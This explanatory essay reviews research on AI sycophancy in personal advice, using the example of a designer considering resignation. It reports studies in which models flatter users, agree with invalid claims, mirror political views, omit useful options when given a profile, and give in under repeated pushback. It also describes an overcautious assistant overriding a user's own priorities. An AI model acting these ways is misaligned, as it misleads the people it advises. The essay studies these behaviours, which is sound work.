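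### A conversation that never mentions values

None of those participants had an adviser. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai reported a preregistered experiment, with its plan fixed in advance, on whether talking to a chatbot changes the priorities people report. They gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas each from an online advice forum. One was about whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current city. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person who posted it and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

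For the second dilemma, 150 of them first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to recommend anything or argue for any value, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody had AI help with the first or third dilemma.

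The questionnaire describes people who care about various things, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each description resembles them. Rahman and colleagues grouped the answers into four broad kinds of value and calculated

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

OC is openness to change, which includes independence. SE is self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. CO is conservation, which includes security and tradition. ST is self-transcendence, or concern for others. The multipliers are question counts. Each score is relative to the person's own average rating, so someone who gives everything a 5 doesn't seem to have stronger priorities than someone who gives everything a 3.

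After the conversation, personal focus had risen more among participants who used a chatbot than among those who read the fixed text. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37), or roughly a third to a half of the standard deviation in scores before any participant used AI. By the third dilemma, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08. How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not reliably predict how far their scores moved.

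The comparison with a fixed text makes it unlikely that the dilemma or the questionnaire alone caused the shift. But the conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time.

This shift has limited bearing on the designer's case. Most of it came from self-enhancement, so it is no evidence that a chatbot would make her care more about independence. Participants were advising strangers, with none of their own income at stake. The researchers started every chat with the same prewritten request for the main things to weigh, because an opening message that revealed a view might have led the chatbot to agree with it. They also did not score which option participants recommended, so we can't tell whether people who wanted the stranger to take the job shifted more than those who wanted the stranger to stay. The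 average moved in much the same direction for all three chatbots.

The chatbots in this experiment never asked anyone to state their values, and the experiments on restaurants, job offers and hiring involved no chatbot, so none of them shows what happens when an assistant asks a person with a leaning what matters most in their decision. An open question might strengthen the effect of the leaning, since the designer can mention whichever values come to mind, while a rating sheet would make her consider every value on it. It might also weaken the effect, if putting her priorities into words made her notice that she had left out the pension. The studies make it reasonable to expect that the leaning has some influence on her answer, but they don't measure how much.

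### Stable values and shifting weights

A person's leaning can affect the values they report even though people's values are fairly stable. Someone who cares about security at 35 will probably still care about it at 40. Rahman and colleagues accept this, but distinguish a person's broad hierarchy of values, which usually changes slowly over years, from the priorities active in a particular judgment, which depend on the situation. The active priorities better predict what someone will choose, but that doesn't make them a reliable guide to what will suit the person. If wanting to leave has helped to form the designer's priorities, they will predict her resignation very well whether or not resigning is good for her.

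In 2008, Simon and colleagues tested how long such shifts last. They repeated the job-offer experiment with 28 students and had them rate the features again a week later. By then, the desirability ratings were back to about where they had started. In a larger follow-up with two pairs of job offers, the ratings of three of the four groups returned to their starting point within 10 to 15 minutes. The ratings of students who had chosen Bonnie's Best did not, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

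The recovery was less complete for weights, which only the one-week experiment followed over time. The students gave these average weights on a scale from 0 to 8:

| | Before the offers | At the decision | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features on which the chosen job was better | 5.70 | 5.90 | 5.16 |
| Features on which the chosen job was worse | 5.70 | 4.57 | 4.75 |
| **Difference** | **0.00** | **1.33** | **0.41** |

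Nearly all of the change in weights when students chose a job came from their caring less about the features they were giving up. A week later, those features had regained only a small part of their weight. The gap between them and the chosen job's strengths narrowed mainly because the weights on those strengths had fallen too. With so few students, 0.41 may be little more than noise. Still, there is better evidence that constructed preferences fade quickly for how much people like a feature than for how much weight they give it.

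Simon and colleagues also stress that the shifts enlarged existing preferences. On average, the students slightly favoured the job they later chose before they saw either offer, and the process turned that slight preference into a clear one. Neither this study nor the earlier one found that people's preferences reversed. So the designer probably did care about independence somewhat more than her colleague does, and wanting to leave exaggerated the difference. The exaggeration would change the right advice only if her real weights made the options almost equally good.

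But the students' decision ended soon after they made it, because they learned before the last set of ratings that both companies had moved out of state. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when people keep returning to a decision, and when the features are new to them, since they may then learn something lasting about what they like. Both conditions apply to someone who has thought about resigning for months and has never worked for herself. Deliberate exercises can also have longer effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute one, aimed directly at people's values, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

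Even a brief shift can do lasting damage if the person acts on it. Simon and colleagues suggest that people overvalue an option when they choose it and may regret the choice once the extra attraction wears off. A shopper can return a coat that looked better in the shop, but the designer's job at the museum may no longer be open by the time security matters to her as much as it used to.

The designer may not notice that her priorities have changed. *Positive Illusions* (2005) followed graduating students through a year of looking for full-time work, in two studies, and found that they thought their preferences had been more consistent than their earlier answers showed. Those with the strongest illusion felt better during the search, were more satisfied with the outcome and received more job offers, so the illusion may have helped them. But it makes memory a poor check on the weights she gives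 her values. If the assistant asked her whether she had always put independence first, she could sincerely say yes, even if she had given a different answer in the spring.

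## Why advisers judged by approval repeat what they were told

When the designer tells the assistant that she values independence most, her wish to leave may already have made independence seem more important to her. How the assistant uses her answer depends partly on which kinds of reply have earned approval in the past. Economists studied this incentive in offices long before AI assistants existed.

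### A reward for matching

When a firm has no objective measure of a worker's performance, it may rely on a supervisor's judgment. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) argued that this gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion, even though the firm only wants them to put in effort. If a worker's report agrees with what the supervisor has found, that is some evidence that the worker looked into the matter, but the worker may also have found out what the supervisor thinks and written the report to match.

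In a simplified version of the model, suppose the designer hires a careers consultant to estimate how many weeks of paid work she would get in her first year of freelancing. Call the true number θ. Her own guess, *m*, is 40 weeks. The consultant's evidence, *s*, comes from similar designers and points to 28. Each figure is θ plus an error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and the two errors are unrelated. Nobody will know θ for a year, so she judges the consultant's report, *r*, by how close it comes to her own view:

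reward = −(r − m)²

If the consultant knows only *s*, the best guess at her view is also the best guess at the truth, because her error could go either way. The consultant therefore reports 28, an honest estimate. Once the consultant knows *m*, the best report is 40, her own number. Hearing it from an expert may well make her more confident in it, but she learns nothing about θ from the report, because the consultant would have said 40 whatever the evidence showed.

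Most advisers know something in between. If the consultant picks up a hint *h* about her view, and all the errors follow a normal distribution, the best report is a mixture:

r = (1 − k)·s + k·h, where k = (σₛ² + σₘ²) / (σₛ² + σₘ² + σₕ²)

Here σₛ, σₘ and σₕ are the typical sizes of the errors in the consultant's evidence, in the designer's view and in the hint. If all three are six weeks, k is two thirds, and a hint of 40 moves the report from 28 to 36. If the typical error in the consultant's evidence is 12 weeks instead, k rises to five sixths and the report to 38. An adviser judged by approval therefore relies most on the hint when the evidence is poorest. Even an honest adviser must ask the client questions, but the answers make the hint more precise and so also increase k.

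A consultant who knows *m* has no reason to look at the evidence, so the reward no longer encourages effort either. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive contracts to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz disagreed, showing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker. The problem in the example comes from paying only for closeness to *m*. A thumbs-up button is closer to that crude rule than to a well-designed contract, since the person pressing it usually has only her own opinion to compare the answer with.

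Advisers may also pander when nobody pays them to agree. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser and client have the same preferences over a set of projects, but the adviser ignores what the client would gain by rejecting them all. Suppose an adviser wants the designer to freelance and knows that trade fairs would suit her better than galleries. If trade fairs appeal to her so little that she would rather stay at the museum, the adviser may recommend galleries because she is more likely to accept them. Che and colleagues found that this can happen even when both parties would be better off with the project the adviser didn't recommend.

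### Where the comparison with values breaks down

The consultant has evidence about weeks of work that the designer lacks, but an assistant has no comparable evidence about how much she cares about independence. Her reported weights may be off, though the assistant has no other source for them. If it applies her weights, it loses no information of its own, and respecting her values requires it to do so.

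The designer can decide how much each consideration matters to her, but not how many weeks galleries will hire her or how secure a freelance income is. An assistant would be right to accept her weights, but it would be sycophantic if it also raised freelancing's security score to suit her hopes. A single thumbs-up covers the whole reply, so she rewards both kinds of agreement.

Human flatterers usually flatter on purpose. Du and colleagues contrast this strategic behaviour with sycophancy in AI, which emerges from training data, training objectives and design choices. An assistant trained on approval could still behave much like the consultant if people reward replies that match their views. Prendergast assumes that they do, so only experiments can show whether this is true.

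### Financial advisers and their fees

Human advisers often have more than one incentive. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained auditors visited financial advisers and presented different investment portfolios. In some, the client had chased returns by buying whatever had recently done well, a habit that benefits advisers financially. Others contained company stock or index funds with very low fees, neither of which is in an adviser's interest.

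The advisers encouraged clients who chased returns, but they also pushed clients toward actively managed funds with higher fees, even those who arrived with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio of index funds and had little reason to change it. An adviser who only wanted to please clients would have praised that portfolio too. The advisers supported a client's leaning when it paid them and often opposed it otherwise, so clients had no more reason to trust their disagreement than their agreement.

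An adviser who told a client with too much company stock to diversify would be giving sound advice, but would also earn a fee from it. The client couldn't tell from that one meeting whether the adviser was motivated by the soundness of the advice or by the fee. An AI assistant may earn no commission when the designer resigns, but its developer can still gain if she likes the conversation enough to come back. That gives the developer a stronger and more immediate reason to care about her approval than about how her first year after resigning goes.

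### What people choose between two answers

After asking people which of two answers they prefer, developers usually train a *preference model* to predict such choices, then use its scores to train the assistant. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) ran the classic test of whether these choices favour answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness and politeness, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

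Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. Its advantage was modest, since no single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Other qualities could also favour an answer that disagreed with the user. For example, people preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

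Training on those preferences had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues had a model write up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes about poems more often, and it more often gave a text kinder feedback when the user liked it. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

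"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also reports a test on 266 common misconceptions. The preference model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error well, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable on the harder misconceptions. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes show how convincing the false answers were, but are only weak evidence that people reward answers because they enjoy being agreed with.

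Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to the question in October 2026 with three datasets and a grader that separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose between answers as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing answers to their own questions. Community Alignment samples people across five countries to study how their values differ. The *gap* is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

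| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims** | **+10.6** | **+8.6** | **+1.5** |
| Gap, accurate factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
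| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the gaps are small, and often largest where agreement is appropriate. They conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that human feedback leads models to flatter. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fairly well. But in Chatbot Arena, the dataset in which real users judge answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was stronger when a user's moral claim was invalid than when a factual claim was accurate.

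Across the datasets, the preference for agreeable answers was stronger when users seemed closed to criticism, for instance because they presented the matter as settled. High stakes had no consistent effect. The gap in Chatbot Arena rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. People may want reassurance about their own health worries but prefer a careful assistant when rating someone else's, though the figures can't establish that.

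### When support becomes a grading rule

Developers also use one AI model to grade another's answers against written criteria, called a rubric. A rubric can reward agreement even if nobody intended it to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers for validating users' views and penalized them for challenging those views. The social harmony rubric discouraged "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

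Another rubric, for user-centricity, told the grader to treat the user as "the authority on their own situation". That is a good rule for the designer's priorities, but her situation also includes her savings and the local market for exhibition designers, which she could easily be wrong about.

For each of 20 values, the researchers trained two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 points before rounding. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at almost six points. A neutral rubric produced 37.9%, so emphasising a value raised the average rate by only about two points.

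The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause this problem. Among twenty values picked at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often rubrics go wrong in practice, but it does show that training can turn a flaw in a rubric into a habit. The average difference grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and it was still rising at the end.

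The training method helps to explain how a slight preference can matter. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose three answers to the designer score 7.0 and an equally good but more agreeable one scores 7.2. The agreeable answer's advantage is about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6. If it had scored 9.0, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. A small bonus for agreement can therefore decide which answer the training favours when the answers are otherwise alike, but differences in accuracy or clarity can easily outweigh it.

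### A profile before the question

Even without further training, a model may agree more when given more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, each written for a fictional person. In one version, a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message. With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024.

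A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models weren't simply reacting to having a profile. With a long conversation about mathematics and science between the matching profile and the message, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no context. Conversations that revealed a person's traits also increased agreement by about two points, even when the conversations were someone else's. A long technical conversation alone slightly reduced agreement.

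This only loosely resembles the consultant learning *m*. The message already contained the user's claim, so the profile didn't reveal what the user thought about it. The profile may have made the model treat the claim as part of the user's identity, or made disagreement seem less fitting, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The profiles were also clearer and more relevant than the information a real assistant usually has, so the effect is probably smaller in everyday use.

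The wording of the message mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to criticism and with 14% of messages from users who invited it. The designer's remark that she doesn't want to let fear decide makes a warning about her pension harder to give, even though it isn't a refusal to listen.

### What users reward

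People may respond differently when the advice concerns their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers 51% of the time on average.

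The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the readers' verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model for eight turns. Those who talked to an affirming model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The written replies in the first two experiments had larger effects.

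In all three experiments, people rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither a warm, human-like style nor being told that the reply came from a person reliably changed how right they felt. Affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

In the consultant's example, *m* stays at 40 while the consultant decides what to report. In these experiments, however, the advice also made people surer of their own view, and they then judged the advice by that strengthened view. If an assistant tells the designer that leaving looks right, she may rate the reply highly partly because it has strengthened the opinion she judges it by.

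Users trust some kinds of agreement more than others. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that varied whether a model paid compliments and whether it adapted its stance to the user's. Adapting its stance made a complimentary model seem less authentic and reduced users' trust in it, but made a neutral model seem more authentic and increased trust. The museum designer might therefore distrust a reply that called her brave and trust one that calmly cited her own priorities, even if both gave the same verdict for the same bad reason.

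People can also mistake agreement for fairness. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which chatbots either affirmed or questioned people's views on political issues such as gun control. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as biased. If that carries over to personal decisions, asking users whether an adviser was objective would be a poor way to find out.

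### Why the gaps are small

The preference for affirming replies in these experiments seems hard to reconcile with gaps of only 1.5 to 10.6 points in the preference data. The gaps are small partly because the two answers in a pair were often equally agreeable. Excluding those pairs, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. People still often chose the less agreeable answer, perhaps because the answers in the remaining pairs differed only slightly in agreeableness and greatly in quality. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, compared replies that took opposite sides on whether the person had behaved well.

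It also matters who is judging. A crowdworker who imagines having written a question has less to lose from a frank answer than someone describing a quarrel with a sister. The most comparable preference data are Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where the gap was 23.4 points. Community Alignment, which used different raters and instructions, had a slightly negative gap for the same kind of claim. The two sets of findings are compatible if people value agreement most when the judgment is about them, and if datasets dilute this effect by mixing such cases with requests for recipes and computer code.

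Small gaps could still have large consequences if training amplifies them, as it did with the supportive rubrics. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the human choices they analysed, and Cheng and colleagues didn't train one on their ratings of trust and intention to return, though a developer might use such ratings to guide a product. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers by a preference model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Human approval is a plausible cause of sycophancy, probably one of several, and its effect depends on whose approval the developer collects and what else the training rewards.

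This evidence is weakest for questions like the designer's. Sharma and colleagues mostly studied facts and feedback on texts, and Cheng and colleagues used forum cases that came with other people's verdicts for comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that their method of scoring answers against a reference doesn't extend to advice or values, where no reference exists. None of these studies asked people for their priorities, gave them advice that followed either those priorities or their leaning, and recorded which advice they preferred. Until someone does, the best available guide is the gap for contested moral and interpersonal claims, which favoured the agreeable answer by 3 to 20 points across all three datasets.

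## What language models do when they know a user's values

If people reward agreement, they encourage an assistant to side with the designer once she has said that independence matters most. To find out whether assistants do this, some researchers have counted the ways an assistant responded to people's values in ordinary use, and others have changed the information a model has about a person and compared its answers.

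### Values in ordinary conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on facts (one of their example questions is "Should I change careers?"). To protect privacy, they had Claude read each conversation and pick one of six labels for how the reply treated the values the user had expressed or strongly implied, or a seventh if it found no such values.

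| How Claude treated the user's values | Share of all conversations | Share of those with values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support: enthusiastically builds on them | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support: works within them, with less force | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement: neither reinforces nor opposes them | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing: respects the concern but takes it in another direction | 6.6% | 10.3% |
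| Mild resistance: subtly brings in other or opposing values | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance: openly challenges them or refuses the request | 3.0% | 4.7% |

When users expressed values, Claude supported those values about two thirds of the time. It strongly resisted mostly when people wanted something harmful, such as hacking techniques. Claude reframed users' values unusually often in conversations about mental health and relationships, so the overall figure may overstate how readily it went along with people who wanted personal advice.

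These labels describe how Claude treated a person's values, but not which option the person was leaning toward. Suppose an assistant told the designer that, since she cares most about independence, she should ask the museum for flexible hours before giving up her pension. That reply supports her value but goes against her leaning toward resigning. A reply telling her to resign for the sake of her independence supports both. Either reply could count as strong support, so a high rate of support is not in itself evidence of sycophancy.

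Huang and colleagues also counted *value mirroring*, which occurs when the same value appears on both sides of a conversation. They found it in 20.1% of supportive conversations in which the user displayed a value, in 15.3% of those in which Claude reframed the value, and in 1.2% of those with strong resistance. The most often mirrored values were authenticity, clarity, professionalism and efficiency. Authenticity came up most in requests for marketing copy, fiction and career materials. Mirroring can occur without flattery, as when a person asks for a clear email and gets one.

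The researchers left open whether the mirroring was "appropriate responsiveness or problematic sycophancy", and their data could not have settled the question. Their privacy tool produced totals for groups of conversations and did not record whether the user or Claude had brought up a value first. Even full transcripts would not have shown what Claude would have told someone with the same values who hoped for the opposite.

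The labels were fairly reliable. Six reviewers checked a sample of 80 conversations and agreed with the label for Claude's response in 90% of them. They had trouble telling mild support from strong, and they noticed that the tool overreported strong support when Claude was writing persuasive text for a user.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares three newer models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, across 309,815 conversations. It scores each conversation on four scales, one of which runs from deference (values such as accommodation and respect for preferences) to caution (values such as harm reduction). Relative to the average conversation, Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward deference by 0.14 standard deviations and Opus 4.6 by 0.09, while Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution by 0.24. These differences are small. If the scores follow a bell curve,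 a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time.

The comparison adjusts for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so two people with the same question and the same values can expect somewhat different treatment from different models. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed people's ideas, while Opus 4.7 more often questioned their assumptions or warned them of risks they hadn't asked about. Models were most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Deferring to users can be a proper way to respect their values, which a cautious assistant can fail to do. An assistant that kept urging the designer to hold on to her pension, even if she gave little weight to security, would be putting its own priorities ahead of hers.

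### Agreement and memory profiles

Testing whether knowledge of a user changes a model's answers requires varying that knowledge. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, and each student sent it an average of 90 queries. The researchers then gave five models ten short accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". In one, a traveller went to a hotel and left a friend who had no visa in the airport for 17 hours. All ten came from a Reddit forum whose readers had blamed the person asking. The researchers counted a reply as agreement if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

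The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that summarized the student's personality based on those conversations.

| Model | Agreement with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
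| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three models, a summary of at most 20 sentences raised agreement far more than the conversations it came from. The prompt with the summary also told the model to use the traits in its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more influence than the information. Two other results fit that suspicion. Agreement did not detectably depend on how accurately a model had understood a student's personality, and Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1 Mini became more agreeable, by 15, 9 and 5 points, after reading conversations that had nothing to do with any student. So the models don't seem to have sided with the students because they had learned what each one cared about.

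Two models mirrored students' political views more closely when they could correctly infer those views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each suggested and explained policies on topics such as taxes and immigration, with and without a student's conversations. On a four-point scale, the students rated how closely each explanation matched their political views. Having the conversations made no reliable difference on its own. But where a student called the model's inference about their politics very accurate, the rating was about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than where the model had inferred nothing.

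An assistant that asks people about their values doesn't have to infer them from homework questions and requests for recipes, as these models had to. The designer, for example, tells it directly that independence comes first. If viewpoint mirroring works the same way in personal decisions, asking would make it easier. That would be welcome if the assistant adopted the weight she gives each value, but harmful if it favored the option she was already leaning toward.

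### Options that go missing

An assistant can also use what it knows about people to decide which options to mention. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this in 13 models. They combined 100 open questions, such as how to earn extra income, with 50 user profiles that covered age, gender, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference, among other things. They pooled all the options that came up in the answers, had a model mark which ones would be useful to each person, and calculated

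useful-item recall = useful options offered ÷ all options useful to that person

The models offered 81.3% of the useful options on average when they had no information about the person, and 43.5% when they had a profile. GPT-5.4's share fell from 87.4% to 34.2%. On the question about extra income, models steered younger people toward online surveys and small digital tasks, and women toward crafts. They were less likely to mention consulting when the person was in poor health.

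A good adviser also narrows the choices, since few people want to hear twenty suggestions, but this measure counts only options that would have suited the person. People might not notice the missing options. Annotators rated the answers 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness without a profile and 4.5 with one.

For the designer, the missing options might be a four-day week, a year's unpaid leave, or a trial trade fair while she keeps her job. An assistant told that she puts independence first might mention none of these. Even if it fairly compared staying at the museum with freelancing, leaving could look best only because the comparison omitted a better option.

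The size of the loss is very uncertain because the paper's own figures are inconsistent. In the main results, Claude Haiku 4.5 offered 30.6% of the useful options when it had both a profile and stored memories. In a later check that appears to use the same settings, it offered 62.5%. In a regression on 800 answers, the estimated effect of the profile was only 5.5 percentage points. All of these figures indicate a loss.

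Wang and colleagues also tried having the models first consider whether they needed the personal information. This largely fixed a more obvious problem, which was that the models put personal details into unrelated answers. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained GDP to a retired police officer by comparing it to crime statistics. The extra step did much less to restore the missing options. Haiku's recall rose from 30.6% to 38.9%, still far below the 83.0% it reached without any information about the person.

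### Reversing a preference

In another test, Wang and colleagues had models assess philosophers for people with strong philosophical opinions. For example, someone whose profile dismissed the ideas associated with Paul Feyerabend asked how significant Feyerabend's influence had been. On a scale where 100 means as balanced as a generic answer, the average score was 86.9 without the profile and 30.9 with it. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the other side.

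The models did badly here, since Feyerabend's influence doesn't depend on who is asking about it. But the same figure could be a good result if the line reversed in the profile were a value, such as the designer's regard for independence, rather than an opinion about the answer. A line such as "prefers working for herself" could be a value or an opinion.

*OP-Bench* found a similar drop in scores when models had memories of the user. Its value-level questions invite a model to endorse exaggerated value claims. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.4 out of 100 for resisting these claims without memory, and between 43.4 and 51.0 with four memory systems. Qwen3-32B fell from 94.0 to between 49.8 and 60.2. The benchmark had only 100 such questions, and a model graded the answers.

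Resistance to false factual claims fell about as far, from 81.0 to between 37.8 and 44.4 for GPT-4o-mini. Memory therefore seems to weaken resistance in general, without making models especially deferential about values. This may be because the models gave stored memories more than twice as much *attention* as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the internal weighting that affects how strongly each piece of text influences the output.

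### Advice that questions the question

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that information about a user can also make a model less accepting. They gave nine models 250 questions from people seeking personal advice. Each model answered each question once on its own and once with a random persona, a short description of someone's age, job, education, intelligence and personality. A smaller model then compared the two answers on measures adapted from ELEPHANT. If the persona had no effect, each answer should win about half the comparisons.

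The answer written with the persona was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more tentative in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8%. Eight of the nine models showed this pattern. With information about the person, a model was usually gentler and more likely to question whether the person was asking the right thing. For the designer, such a model might respond with sympathy about the committee meetings and then a question about whether she wants to escape them rather than the museum.

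This is good evidence against the idea that a model will agree with people more if it knows more about them, but the measure is relative, so both answers in a pair may have accepted most of what the user assumed. The personas were also unrelated to the questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether a challenge suited the real person, and the grader might have mistaken a reply that dwelt on an irrelevant trait for a fresh perspective. An assistant can also question the designer's reasons for leaving and still tell her to leave.

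Kelley and Riedl found the opposite tendency in debates. Each model defended a position, and the user then said they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. The reply written with a persona was the more "open" one in 70.4% of pairs, which Kelley and Riedl treat as a loss of independence. However, their grader judged openness largely by hedging, questions and acknowledgements. In the advice test, they classed very similar language as tone, and it increased by almost exactly the same amount. Both results may reflect a single tendency to write more tentatively when the model has information about the user.

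Their longer debates measure yielding better. Two copies of one model, Qwen3 235B, argued for ten rounds, and the researchers recorded when the defender switched sides. Describing the opponent's persona to the defender did not make it switch more often. When the opponent argued from personal experience, citing family, work and feelings, the estimated odds of a switch were about 2.4 times as high as with generic arguments.

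### Long-term goals against immediate wishes

Kelley and Riedl used the same ten-round method on GoalPref-Bench, a benchmark they built that is closer to the designer's situation. In each of its 250 invented scenarios, a person's immediate preference gets in the way of a long-term goal. For example, someone wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts to building up slowly. The assistant receives instructions to help with the goal, facts the person has overlooked, and a note that an agreeable answer would satisfy the person and earn better reviews. A simulated user then keeps pushing for the easier option.

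Here the goal corresponds to a value and the immediate preference to a leaning, and the assistant knows that they conflict. Qwen3 235B gave in to the preference more often as the conversation went on, and the odds of this multiplied by about 1.4 each round. A persona alone again made no difference, but appeals to personal experience multiplied the odds by about 4.6.

Giving in is clearly a failure in these scenarios, because the person's goal stays the same. A real conversation is harder to judge. If the designer told the assistant that after nine years of those meetings she comes home with no energy left for her son, she would be pressuring it, but also showing it how much independence and family time matter to her. A good adviser might then give those values more weight without becoming more optimistic about what freelancers earn. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can respond this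 way.

Kelley and Riedl argue that knowing the user makes a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and more accommodating when it acts as a peer. They count the goal scenarios as peer conversations, although the assistant's instructions read like those of a coach helping a client. Pushback could be a simpler explanation for much of the difference, because the simulated users in the longer tests argued with the model for ten rounds, while nobody argued with it in the advice test. If pushback is the cause, the designer's assistant might question her framing in its first reply and then drop the point once she had explained how she felt.

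### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | What the model knew about the user | What it had to do | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Two weeks of real conversations, or a personality summary | Judge personal conflicts; explain policies | A model for conflicts; the students for policies |
| Wang and colleagues | A ten-part profile, invented memories, or both | Suggest options; assess philosophers | A model, with some human checks |
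| *OP-Bench* | Memories from long conversations between people | Respond to exaggerated value claims | A model |
| Kelley and Riedl | A random persona, mostly personality and background | Give advice; defend a position or a goal | A model |

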